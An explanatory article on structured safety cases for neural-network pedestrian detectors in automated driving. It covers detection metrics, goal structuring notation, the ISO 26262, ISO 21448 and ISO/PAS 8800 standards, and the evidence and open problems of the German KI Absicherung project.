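# Structured assurance cases for machine-learning perception in automated driving

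## Learned perception, safety cases and goal structuring notation

An automated vehicle must detect what is on the road around it before it can decide how to drive. This task, called perception, involves identifying pedestrians, vehicles, lane markings and signs in data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Nobody has managed to write rules that recognise every pedestrian in every image, so developers train neural networks for perception. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many numerical weights, often millions. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit examples that people have labelled. The method works well on average, but a trained network occasionally misses a person in plain view, and its developers cannot tell from the weights when that will happen.

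An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Since about 2017, carmakers, suppliers and research institutes have tried to write such cases for machine-learned perception. Examples include the work of Germany's KI Absicherung project and the case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the SMIRK case, which follows AMLAS, a process from the University of York. The journal version of AMLAS is *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025).

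### From a camera frame to a braking decision

A camera on the vehicle captures perhaps twenty images, or frames, a second. Software scales each frame and passes its pixel values through a neural network, which returns many candidate boxes. Each box has a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A clean-up step then removes near-duplicates and boxes that score below a chosen threshold. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes the ideal task as a function from camera images to sets of boxes, and the detector as a second function that approximates it. Any frame on which the two functions differ is a misperception.

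A tracker links the detector's bounding boxes from frame to frame, estimates how each object moves and can bridge a short gap in detections. Sensor fusion compares the tracks with radar or lidar data. The planner then predicts where a pedestrian will walk and determines whether the car should slow down. One missed frame may therefore have no effect, but twenty in a row can leave the pedestrian out of the planner's input for a full second, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres.

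### Scoring a detector

Testers score a detector against ground truth, the boxes annotators drew. They usually count a predicted box as matching a labelled one if the intersection over union (IoU) of the two boxes reaches a set threshold. IoU is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but sits 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, a common choice, they match.

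For example, the detector might return four boxes on a small test with five labelled pedestrians. The table ranks the boxes by confidence, and each row gives the precision and recall for that box and all those ranked above it.

| Confidence | IoU with nearest label | Outcome | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | true positive | 1/1 | 1/5 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | true positive | 2/2 | 2/5 |
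| 0.70 | 0.10 | false positive | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | true positive | 3/4 | 3/5 |

The third box, perhaps around a signpost, matches no label well enough and is a false positive. Two pedestrians have no matching box and are false negatives. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, here 3 of 5, or 0.6. If the developers raise the confidence threshold to 0.8, precision rises to 1.0 and recall falls to 0.4. If the testers instead require an IoU of 0.7, the last box becomes a false positive and its pedestrian a false negative, although the network's output is the same.

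Mean average precision (mAP) summarises all this in one number. For each class, testers take the precision at every true positive in the ranking, count zero for every object the detector never found, and average over the labelled objects, which here gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.55. They then average over classes. If vehicles scored 0.75, the mAP over the two classes would be 0.65. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds.

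These scores are useful for comparing detectors, but they have a weakness as evidence of safety because a missed pedestrian counts the same wherever the pedestrian is. In *The missing link*, Salay and colleagues point out that a false negative may be hazardous close to the car but harmless far away.

### Safety cases and their notation

In an article for the occupational-safety body KAN, Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering recommend assurance cases for technologies with too little real-world experience behind them. In the recursive method they describe, the writer of the case states a claim, names the premises from which it follows, and treats each premise as a new claim until every remaining claim has its own evidence. Many of these steps hold only under assumptions, which the writer records.

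Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw such an argument. Researchers at the University of York developed it in the early 1990s, and the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines its current form. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, states a claim. A strategy explains how a claim follows from the sub-claims beneath it, and a solution points to an item of evidence. Three other elements attach to the side of the argument. Context fixes the scope of a claim, an assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification gives the reason for a claim or a step. Solid arrowheads mark support and hollow ones mark context. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument that is not yet developed.

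Context for a driving function nearly always includes the operational design domain (ODD). ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, defines it in its standard ISO 21448 as the specific conditions for which developers designed a driving automation system; roads, weather, light, speeds and traffic all belong to it. A fragment of a case for a pedestrian detector, with invented figures, might then read:

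- Goal G1: Missed pedestrians do not make the emergency braking system unreasonably risky within its ODD.
- Context C1, attached to G1: The ODD is dry urban streets in daylight at up to 50 km/h.
- Strategy S1, under G1: Argument from an upper limit on the share of pedestrians missed at braking distance.
- Goal G2, under S1: Within the ODD, the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians who are less than 30 metres away.
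- Assumption A1, attached to G2: The test images represent the ODD.
- Solution Sn1, under G2: Report of a test on 10,000 labelled pedestrians.

A reviewer can challenge this fragment at several points. Annotators may have overlooked pedestrians, so the report may undercount misses. The test images may all come from one summer in one city. Even if G2 is true, G1 may not follow, because most of the few missed pedestrians could be children, or the misses could come in long unbroken runs. Each of these is a defeater, safety engineers' term for a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. The diagram shows a reviewer where to look for defeaters, but SCSC warns that it does not establish that the argument is true.

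### Ordinary software under ISO 26262

The main safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, meaning freedom from unreasonable risk due to malfunctions. Developers begin with a hazard analysis. In an example from ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the hazard is an airbag that deploys without cause, and the safety goal is that it deploys only in a crash that requires it. The design uses two independent accelerometers and two firing circuits, both of which must close for the airbag to deploy.

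Each safety goal receives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the situation and how well they could control it, and it determines how strictly developers must work. Numerical targets apply only to random hardware failures, such as a sensor wearing out, whose frequency engineers can estimate. Software does not wear out, and a programming mistake produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2012), a set of slides from a review of a 2009 draft, states that software has no failure rate.

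The safety argument for code therefore rests on how it was developed. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reduce this argument to the principle that sufficiently rigorous development lowers the residual risk from software failure to an acceptable level. They count 83 methods in the software part of the standard, including coding guidelines, inspections, unit tests and measures of test coverage. The standard recommends the demanding methods more strongly at higher ASILs. The safety case traces each hazard through safety goals and software requirements to the test results.

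This reasoning had critics before the discussion turned to neural networks. In a set of slides, Van Eikema Hommes judged a good process necessary but not sufficient, because the draft gave no way to identify the design errors that cause hazards. The slides also list confirmation bias as a weakness of safety cases and suggest that independent reviewers do their own hazard analysis instead of checking whether the developer's case is correct.

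### Why the argument breaks down for a trained network

ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification against which engineers can verify each step of the design. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" People grasp such categories partly through examples, and rules capture them only in part. The training set cannot replace the missing specification because it is finite, may not represent the road, and tends to contain few dangerous cases, which are rare. Engineers can still write partial specifications. For instance, the paper suggests that a nine-foot limit on a pedestrian's height could filter out some false positives.

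The weights are also unreadable, which rules out line-by-line inspection. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much each obstacle limits verification and testing. They weighted every method by how strongly the standard recommends it, then calculated the share that stays usable, averaged over the four ASILs. With readable code but no specification, about half stays usable (0.50 for verification, 0.52 for testing). With a specification but an unreadable implementation, the share is 0.97 for testing but only 0.26 for verification. A pedestrian detector lacks both a specification and a readable implementation, and they did not score that combination.

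Salay and colleagues had earlier reviewed the 34 techniques that apply to single software units. They found that about 40%, such as a ban on reusing variable names, had no meaning for a neural network. Others still apply. Engineers can inject faults by breaking connections or altering weights, and they can run black-box tests as before. But most of the highly recommended techniques that apply unchanged are for the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

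The most fundamental difference between a trained model and ordinary code is that the model always errs at some rate. A developer who finds a fault in ordinary code can hope to remove it, but a network still makes errors after training has gone exactly as planned, and retraining may move them elsewhere. Salay and colleagues add that the measured error rate is only a statistical estimate, and the rate on the road may differ. They doubt that more or better training data alone could make the rate acceptable at high ASILs, and they recommend redundancy, such as a second recogniser trained on different data. A safety argument for a network therefore has to rely on measured error rates, which the argument for code was designed to avoid.

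### Safety of the intended functionality

The industry created a second framework for errors of this kind. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), experts realized during the revision of ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018 that a vehicle could violate a safety goal even when none of its parts had failed. A working group addressed the problem under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO issued a preliminary specification in 2019 and the full standard, ISO 21448, in June 2022. The full standard extended the scope to all levels of driving automation.

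SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk due to functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits in what the system can do. It includes foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks. ISO 26262 still covers faults in the computer that runs the network, while ISO 21448 explicitly covers the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms. The ISO 21448 account of cause and effect fits a detector well. For example, low sun behind a pedestrian can be a triggering condition. It activates a functional insufficiency, the network's poor performance on backlit figures, and the output is a false negative, which *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives as an example of a detector's output error. The car then fails to brake, and harm follows if the pedestrian is in its path and nobody regains control in time.

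The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that hazard identification makes unknown hazardous scenarios known, and mitigation then makes them safe. Developers must also argue that the residual risk from scenarios they never found is acceptably small, which is the hardest part for a network that constantly receives new images.

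SOTIF did not settle how well a network must perform. Salay and Czarnecki, working from the draft, observed that it addressed performance limits in hazard analysis and vehicle-level testing but had no software requirements like those of ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800, the December 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, addresses the software level. ISO listed the 2022 SOTIF standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, for revision in October 2025.

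### Early safety arguments for neural networks

Researchers used GSN to argue the safety of neural networks before they applied it to automated driving. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), Kurd and Kelly placed four sub-goals under the claim that a network is acceptably safe: it maps inputs to outputs correctly, behaves predictably and repeatably, tolerates faulty inputs and creates no hazardous outputs. With Austin, they developed these criteria and a matching safety lifecycle in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (2007). Their diagram defines a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or target function, but nobody can write down that function for pedestrians. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann applied the approach to automated driving in 2017. They claimed only that the residual risk from an object detector's functional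 insufficiencies is acceptable, and divided the argument by the causes of those insufficiencies, such as training data that do not reflect the road. In *A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2020), Wozniak, Cârlan and colleagues returned to the style of ISO 26262. They presented a reusable pattern for showing that a learned component implements its safety requirements, and tried it on a pedestrian avoidance system. In *The missing link*, Salay and colleagues found the proposals of Kurd and of Burton too high-level, and saw no argument in existing work that properly tied a component's performance to the safety of the whole vehicle.

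### When a sub-claim counts as discharged

A safety case pattern sets out which claims to make. Whether the evidence for them is enough depends on the acceptance criterion. ISO 21448 defines this as the level at which risk stops being unreasonable, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres. It calls the test result that would demonstrate this level a validation target. For claims lower in the safety case, the criterion may be a maximum miss rate.

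A sub-claim is discharged when its evidence meets the case's acceptance criterion under the stated assumptions and those assumptions have their own support. It is discharged only under assumptions when the evidence meets the criterion but an assumption the result depends on lacks such support. It is open when the evidence does not meet the criterion or concerns a different claim, or when the case sets no criterion.

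Goal G2 sets a limit of 1 miss in 1,000. If the case demands 95% confidence and the detector misses 3 of the 10,000 test pedestrians, the upper confidence limit is about 0.08%, and the evidence meets the criterion. With 6 misses, the observed rate of 0.06% is still below the limit, but the upper confidence limit is about 0.12%, so G2 stays open. Both calculations treat the pedestrians as independent, which they are not if most of them come from a few video clips. Until someone shows that the test images represent the ODD, even the result with 3 misses discharges G2 only under assumptions. This status applies only to G2. Meeting a criterion does not show that it is strict enough, so G1 needs a separate argument that 1 miss in 1,000 is few enough.

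## How the KI Absicherung project argued the safety of a pedestrian detector

KI Absicherung (German for "safeguarding AI") was a research project in which German carmakers, suppliers and research institutes worked out how to argue that a learned pedestrian detector is safe. It ran from July 2019 to June 2022. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, the 24 partners had a budget of €41 million, and the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action contributed €19.2 million. Volkswagen led the consortium, and Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute for data analysis and AI, coordinated the scientific work. Audi, BMW, Opel, Bosch, Continental, Valeo and ZF also took part.

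The project came out of an initiative by the VDA, the German automotive industry's association. *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, Hüger and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as an industrial consensus on a method for finding the insufficiencies of AI functions, making them measurable and mitigating them. The project used pedestrian detection to demonstrate the method. *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), the final report of the supplier Valeo, adds that the partners wanted a code of practice that experts would accept, and that they planned to take their findings to standards bodies and certifiers. Such a consensus helps in writing a standard, but it is not evidence that the method works, and most of the companies that agreed on the method would also be the ones to apply it.

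The project covered only the AI function, while a sister project, VVM, covered the whole chain of functions in an automated vehicle. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), a set of slides from the supplier Continental, describes the use case as pedestrian detection in single frames from a camera or lidar. The argument therefore covers the detector's output on each frame, and other components have to handle cases where the detector misses a pedestrian in several consecutive frames.

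### The safety concerns

The partners built their argument around known weaknesses of deep neural networks (DNNs), which are networks with many layers of weights. Engineers call these weaknesses DNN safety concerns. Two papers from 2020 prepared the ground. Willers and colleagues described the concerns and ways to mitigate them, and Schwalbe and colleagues proposed a structure for the safety argument. In the later slides, Schwalbe sorts twelve concerns into four groups:

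| Group | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Data | Wrong or missing labels; poor separation of training and test data; unrepresentative data; an inadequate description of the ODD; changes in the road environment over time; unknown behaviour in rare critical situations |
| Network | Unreliable confidence scores; brittleness; incomprehensible behaviour; implausible outputs |
| Metrics | Scores that do not reflect safety |
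| Other | Excessive use of memory, power or computing time |

Brittleness means that a small disturbance in the image, or the small change from one frame to the next, can alter the output.

Like the functional insufficiencies of ISO 21448, a safety concern does no harm until something triggers it, such as snow in Schwalbe's example. Schwalbe wants developers to address every possible combination of triggering event and concern. This is demanding, because twelve concerns and fifty triggering events would already make 600 pairs, without counting events that occur together, such as snow at dusk. The rule also leaves an obvious defeater, because nobody can show that the list of triggering events is complete.

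### The causal model

To turn the list of concerns into an argument, the project's researchers borrowed a model from the study of dependable computers. In this model a fault puts a system into an erroneous state, and the erroneous state may lead to a failure that other people or systems notice. The researchers applied each term to the detector:

- The failure is a breach of the detector's safety contract, which states what the detector guarantees provided that listed assumptions about its inputs and surroundings hold.
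- The erroneous state is an insufficiency in the trained network.
- The faults behind it are errors in running the network or limitations in the training data. The researchers also count causes that better data may not remove, such as a type of network that cannot represent the task accurately.

Suppose hardly any training images show people in wheelchairs. The network then recognises wheelchair users poorly, and in some frame it misses one whom the contract requires it to find. Developers can make this insufficiency less likely by collecting more images of wheelchair users during design. They can also use a radar during operation to detect obstacles that the camera misses, which limits the effect of any insufficiency that remains.

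Both kinds of control have difficulties. Critical scenes are scarce, so developers struggle to collect enough of them. A monitor that detects a problem at run time is useful only if the vehicle can then continue or stop safely.

The model is helpful because it does not require a perfect network. The project assumed from the start that a fusion and monitoring component would check the detector's results over time and compare them with radar and lidar, so the acceptance criterion for the detector can be fairly modest. For example, the researchers suggested that the detector should be both correct and confident on 95% of inputs, with the remaining errors spread evenly over all scenarios. The chance that the detector and the fusion component both miss the same pedestrian should then be low enough. That chance depends on how often the two fail together, and the example includes no figure for that.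 The researchers used 95% to illustrate a criterion and did not derive it from an acceptable accident rate.

### Four categories of evidence

Ideally, developers would measure the probability of failure in a large, representative test, but the project's researchers considered this feasible only for trivial cases. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, testers need about 3,000 independent pedestrians and no misses. The same assurance for every combination of six factors, such as weather, clothing and distance, with five values each, would require about 47 million labelled pedestrians across 15,625 combinations. The project therefore combined four categories of evidence: residual failure rates, evaluation of insufficiencies, design-time controls and operation-time controls.

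Residual failure rates are direct estimates of performance, such as the share of pedestrians the detector misses. The researchers set several conditions for using them in a safety case. The test report has to state which part of the input space it covers and show that the data cover it well enough for the result to be statistically significant. It should also break the errors down by type and analyse their causes. Testers have to justify their choice of IoU threshold and define which false negatives are relevant, because the usual scores weight a missed pedestrian the same as a signpost mistaken for one. Even then, the researchers doubted that failure rates alone would be statistically meaningful, because a network can respond very differently to two similar images, and a good result on one is therefore weak evidence of a good result on the other.

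Tests for specific insufficiencies, such as poor generalisation, brittleness, unfairness or unreliable confidence, are meant to justify extending results from tested images to untested ones. They can also cast doubt on a good failure rate. If a detector misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians on clean images but 1 in 50 on slightly blurred ones, the first figure is a poor guide to its performance in rain. The researchers explained the procedure only for brittleness, where developers test the network on disturbed images and derive the strength of the disturbances from the ODD and the sensor. They expected tests for the other properties to follow the same pattern, but each would need its own metric and justified limit.

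Design-time controls are steps that developers take while building the network, such as choosing a better architecture or better training data. The evidence for them is weaker. The researchers conceded that developers often cannot measure how much such a control improves the detector, and then have to argue qualitatively. Developers can measure how rigorously they applied the control, but relying on this is the process-based reasoning of ISO 26262, which is open to the objection that a good process is not sufficient.

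Operation-time controls act while the vehicle is driving. If monitoring detects that the car has left its ODD, the car can hand control to a human driver or switch to another perception component. Some checks are simple, such as using a map to confirm that the car is still in the permitted area or a rain sensor to measure rain. Others use a trained model to recognise images unlike the training data. For these, the researchers asked for a test of how well the monitor separates familiar from unfamiliar images, and for proof that its own training and test data are sufficient. A learned monitor therefore needs a small safety case of its own, which raises many of the same questions about data as the detector's.

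### How the analysts came across the cyclists

One of the project's design-time controls was a visual analytics tool, a program that helps people search test results for patterns. Engineers used it on a network that detected pedestrians by assigning a class to every pixel. The tool had a table that listed properties of each image, such as brightness and number of pedestrians. It also listed properties of each pedestrian, such as size, position and how well the network had detected them. Users could filter the table, plot any two properties against each other and open the images that the points came from.

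In one plot, the engineers compared each pedestrian's height in pixels with the IoU between the network's result and the label. Larger pedestrians generally scored better, as expected, but a few scored badly. When the engineers drew a box around these points, the tool displayed the corresponding images. Some of the people labelled as pedestrians were riding bicycles.

An average over the test set would have hidden this pattern. The researchers acknowledged that it is still only a hypothesis, and that an analyst would next have to investigate whether the network really detects cyclists too poorly. The example also raises the question of whether the contract covers cyclists. If it does, the network may have an insufficiency that the developers need to correct. If it does not, either the labels are wrong or another component must find the cyclists. The tool cannot settle this question, and it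 can reveal only patterns in properties that somebody has recorded. These points would not have stood out in this way if the table had not included the pedestrians' size.

### Evidence workstreams

Machine-learning developers know how to improve a network, while safety engineers know what a safety case requires. To bring them together, the project created evidence workstreams, in which four roles share the work:

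- The method developer builds a measure against a particular insufficiency, states what data it needs and defines metrics for its effect.
- The data engineer creates and manages the dataset and estimates how well it covers the possible inputs.
- The test engineer specifies the tests that will show whether the measure is effective.
- The safety engineer checks that the measure and the results are valid and turns them into evidence for the assurance case.

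The work begins with a catalogue of possible measures. Method developers and safety engineers rank the measures for each insufficiency and select the most promising. The test engineer then designs an effectiveness test, and the data engineer checks whether the dataset can support a statistically significant result. The developers implement and compare the measures only after both steps. If a measure proves effective, it goes into the system and its test results go into the safety case.

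If a measure fails, the team can combine it with others, optimise the combination and test again, or choose another measure from the catalogue. It can also revisit the requirements and the system architecture, for example to add a second sensor or narrow what the detector has to guarantee. The catalogue had many entries besides Valeo's work. The engineering firm umlaut planned heatmaps that show which pixels influenced the network, so that a monitor could recognise anomalies. The *KI Absicherung* page of the research institute fortiss lists a way to calculate the largest disturbance a network can tolerate while still detecting correctly.

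The team defines the test before it implements the measure, which is a strength of this procedure. But repeating the loop increases the chance that a useless measure will pass by luck. If a team tries twenty useless measures and each has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. A safety case should therefore report the failed attempts along with the successful one, and the team should confirm the success on fresh data.

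According to Nagel, the partners held workshops on single mechanisms from June 2020, each with a safety expert known as a "safety buddy". In the first half of 2021 they decided to group several mechanisms around a common concern instead. One workstream dealt with brittleness and another with unreliable confidence scores.

### How the pieces fit together in GSN

The researchers used GSN to connect the evidence to the safety goals, and the partners had a GSN editor built for this purpose. In outline, a safety goal is at the top, the causal model guides its breakdown into requirements, and evidence from the four categories supports the lowest goals. Safety engineers worked down from hazards while machine-learning experts worked up from the concerns, and connecting the two was harder than this outline suggests. Nagel reports that in the project's final half-year it was still an open question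 how to derive the requirements for the network and relate them to the concerns.

Valeo's solution relied on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis used to find actions of a control system that are unsafe in a given situation. Here the unsafe action is failing to brake when a pedestrian is within the zone that is critical at the car's current speed. The engineers then described ways this could happen, called loss scenarios. Each scenario consists of a safety concern, a triggering event and the possible consequences, and leads to a requirement for the network. An invented example might combine low sun with brittleness and lead to a requirement that the detector keep to a stated miss rate on overexposed images. Valeo argued that if the network meets all of these requirements, the loss scenarios do not occur and the perception system receives the output it needs.

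This step closes the gap that Salay and colleagues had found between a component's performance and the safety of the vehicle. But the conclusion follows only if the loss scenarios are complete, so Valeo's engineers searched for more, and the search produced additional requirements. No such search can prove that nothing is missing, so completeness remains an assumption.

The partners also used safety contracts to divide the argument into modules. One team could argue that the network tolerates blur, for instance, and pass only the resulting guarantee to the team working on the level above. This is routine in ordinary software engineering, but a neural network's guarantee holds only with some probability, and at the end of 2020 the partners were still discussing what such a guarantee could look like.

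One method the project tried was Dempster-Shafer theory, which combines uncertain evidence mathematically. An expert divides a total weight of 1 among three judgements, that the goal is met, that it is not met, or that the evidence does not decide. If the weights are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, support for the goal lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and the gap is the undecided weight. If a higher goal needs two such sub-goals, and the judgements are independent, the lower limit falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the upper to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An argument with many moderately supported branches can therefore have very weak support at the top, which a GSN diagram without numbers does not show.

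Valeo applied the method to the brittleness workstream and assessed two networks under two types of disturbance at three strengths each. Experts had to judge how far the test results supported each goal before the results could be combined, and the calculation cannot correct for overconfidence in those judgments.

### What the partners completed and what they left open

Nagel reports that Valeo met all six project milestones in full and that the consortium had defined 147 results, from synthetic images to guidelines. Valeo planned to use its findings in parking, driving and sensor products from 2025. Nagel is also unusually frank about the parts of the safety argument that did not work.

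The clearest case is an early GSN argument that relied on a variational autoencoder from Bosch as a run-time monitor. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The engineers expected it to reconstruct familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so that a large reconstruction error would warn of an image outside the training domain. Valeo tested this on Synthia, a public set of simulated driving scenes, because the project's own images varied too little in weather and light. The engineers trained the autoencoder on dawn scenes, then showed it new dawn scenes along with scenes in rain, in autumn and on winter nights.

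The engineers could not tell from the reconstruction error which conditions an image came from, and five alternative measures did no better. They also trained a second network to label every pixel of the dawn scenes. Its output was unusable in the other conditions, so the monitor should have raised an alarm there. They compared the network's results with the reconstruction errors by eye, looked at about 50 further images and found no correlation. Valeo concluded that it could not confirm that the monitor was effective for its intended use.

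The result does not show that such monitors never work, since it comes from one autoencoder, trained on one kind of simulated scene, and a rough comparison by eye. But the safety case needed positive evidence that this monitor worked, and without it the sub-claim remained open. The episode also supports the project's method, because the partners had drawn the monitor into their diagram before anyone knew whether it was effective, and the effectiveness test exposed the problem.

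The partners left two other fragments out of the overall argument. One, based on a mechanism called Meta LRP, had no experimental evidence behind it. The other was the example on which they had first practised their argument, a monitor that checks whether pixels outside an object's bounding box influenced its classification. The team found this example too simplified and specific. It also dealt with a monitor instead of the pedestrian detector, and it followed a strategy they had since abandoned. Leaving both fragments out was right, but the final argument therefore contains less than the number of mechanisms in the project might suggest.

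A more general difficulty was showing that any measure works. If developers train the same network twice, they get slightly different scores, so a single improved score may be luck. They can train each network several times and compare the averages, but this takes a great deal of computing time. Valeo therefore tried to obtain several different networks from one training run. Near the end of training, its engineers abruptly increased the size of the steps by which the weights change, then reduced it again. In the first trial, the resulting networks varied less than networks trained separately, so a developer who relied on them would underestimate the role of chance and might mistake a lucky result for a real effect. Later trials with other settings did not clearly match separate training either. Five networks per setting were probably too few to identify a trend, and Valeo recommended further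 work.

Some questions about data also stayed unresolved. A training set that matches real traffic contains few rare situations, and adding many more makes it unrepresentative. In 2020 Valeo's team identified the balance between overall performance and rare cases as an important open question. It later created a reusable GSN pattern in which developers argue that the data meets a minimum coverage of every situation and strikes an appropriate balance between common and rare ones. Developers still have to choose the minimum and justify the balance for their own ODD.

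Finally, the partners had little evidence about the vehicle as a whole. In mid-2021, most of their test results concerned pedestrian detection in two-dimensional images. The project had largely set aside the other components behind a braking decision, such as path prediction and planning, so Valeo's study of how far the test results carried over had to assume fictitious algorithms for them. The GSN argument connects the detector to the braking decision through assumptions about components that the project did not build or test.

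### The researchers' verdict and the projects that followed

The 2022 paper that set out the argument concluded that a convincing assurance case for a learned perception function is possible on two conditions. Developers have to acknowledge the network's insufficiencies openly in the system's design, and they have to be able to determine the remaining failures with sufficient confidence. This in turn requires a definition of acceptable residual risk that society and the law recognise, which the paper called an open challenge. It also left open how to weigh quantitative against qualitative evidence and how to keep a case up to date as the system changes.

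The first condition is largely a matter of engineering, and the project made progress on it. Its causal model and the assumed fusion component both treat the network's errors as normal. The second condition is harder, as Valeo's trouble with chance effects shows. A consortium of companies and institutes cannot determine by itself how much residual risk the public should accept. Until someone does, the argument's top-level claim has no agreed criterion that evidence could meet, and better tests cannot settle it.

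Nagel reports that Valeo and other partners went on to join the effort to write ISO/PAS 8800. KI Absicherung also has a successor project, Safe AI Engineering. The rail project safe.trAIn, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025, addressed the same problem for driverless regional trains. Two Fraunhofer institutes from KI Absicherung worked on it, and Weiß, Drabek and colleagues report in *safe.trAIn* that their part was to demonstrate the trustworthiness of AI methods for autonomous rail transport.

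The *Landscape of AI Safety Concerns* (2024) builds on the list of concerns by proposing a method for building an assurance case, which is to show that each concern is absent. It uses a driverless regional train as its example. The method gives developers a clearer task than a general instruction to mitigate weaknesses, but it also makes the argument depend heavily on the list, because the case will omit any weakness that nobody has listed.

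## What ISO/PAS 8800 expects of an assurance argument

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a publicly available specification (PAS) on the safety of AI in road vehicles. A PAS needs less formal agreement than a full International Standard, so it can appear sooner. Several KI Absicherung partners helped write ISO/PAS 8800. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *AI regulation and AI standardization*, Simon Burton, who had co-written the 2017 safety argument for object detectors, played a leading role.

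ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) focuses on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for the document to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk. A developer therefore cannot conform simply by reaching a prescribed accuracy.

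### The division of work with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

A camera-based detector needs ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the trained network and the AI system built around it. ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function, all parts without AI, and conventional code inside the AI system, such as a program that resizes images. ISO 21448 also applies when the function relies on complex sensors. The paper's example, a network that estimates the charge in a car battery, has no such sensors and needs only ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262.

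ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. Engineers carry it out for the whole vehicle under the older standards and then allocate safety requirements to the AI system.

This arrangement can lead developers to overlook a network. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software mistakes a road beside the motorway for the motorway, and the car wrongly offers hands-off driving. The paper's ISO 26262 analysis gave this hazard no ASIL, partly because the driver remains responsible for the car, so ordinary quality management would suffice. Its SOTIF analysis found that the same feature could cause severe injuries and that drivers could not always prevent the collision. The paper concludes that developers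 should apply ISO/PAS 8800 to such a network even though it has no ASIL.

### The AI safety lifecycle

Developers start by defining the possible inputs and deriving AI safety requirements from the requirements allocated to the system. They then specify and collect data, choose an architecture, train the model and verify it against its requirements. After engineers integrate the AI system into the vehicle, they validate it there. Monitoring continues after release, and a modified system needs new approval before it returns to the road.

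The process is iterative. If the AI system fails to meet an AI safety requirement, or meets it for only part of its inputs, developers must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding vehicle system. Skoglund and colleagues explain that this team can restrict the operating conditions, add a different kind of sensor or build in redundancy. The rule is sensible because the people who can design around a network's known weaknesses learn about them.

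### The clause on assurance arguments

Clause 8 deals with the assurance argument in about six pages. It covers the argument's context, the categories of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and the evaluation of the argument. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, Britain's national standards body, helps to show what these topics involve in practice by applying the specification to a road-sign detector.

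The context includes the inputs for which the claims should hold. Hawkins describes these inputs by the conditions on the road, which the ODD specifies, and by the technical form of the data, such as image size and resolution. Changing the camera can therefore undermine an argument even if the car still drives on the same roads.

The evidence in Hawkins's example fits the four categories from KI Absicherung fairly well. The detector's score on a test set is a direct measure of performance, and a test in artificial haze evaluates a specific insufficiency. Balancing the training data is a design-time control. At run time, a pre-processing step can reject images that are too dark or noisy, and the vehicle can then enter a safe state.

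In their article for KAN, Adler and Kläs outline an approach with two independent lines of argument. In the first, developers argue that they have reduced the risk as far as practicable, taking costs and benefits into account. In the second, they provide quantitative evidence that the reduction is sufficient. The approach fed into a research project whose partners contributed to the work on PAS 8800. The second line is needed because a detector may still be unsafe after developers have done everything practicable. The quantitative evidence also needs a qualitative argument that the test images represent the ODD.

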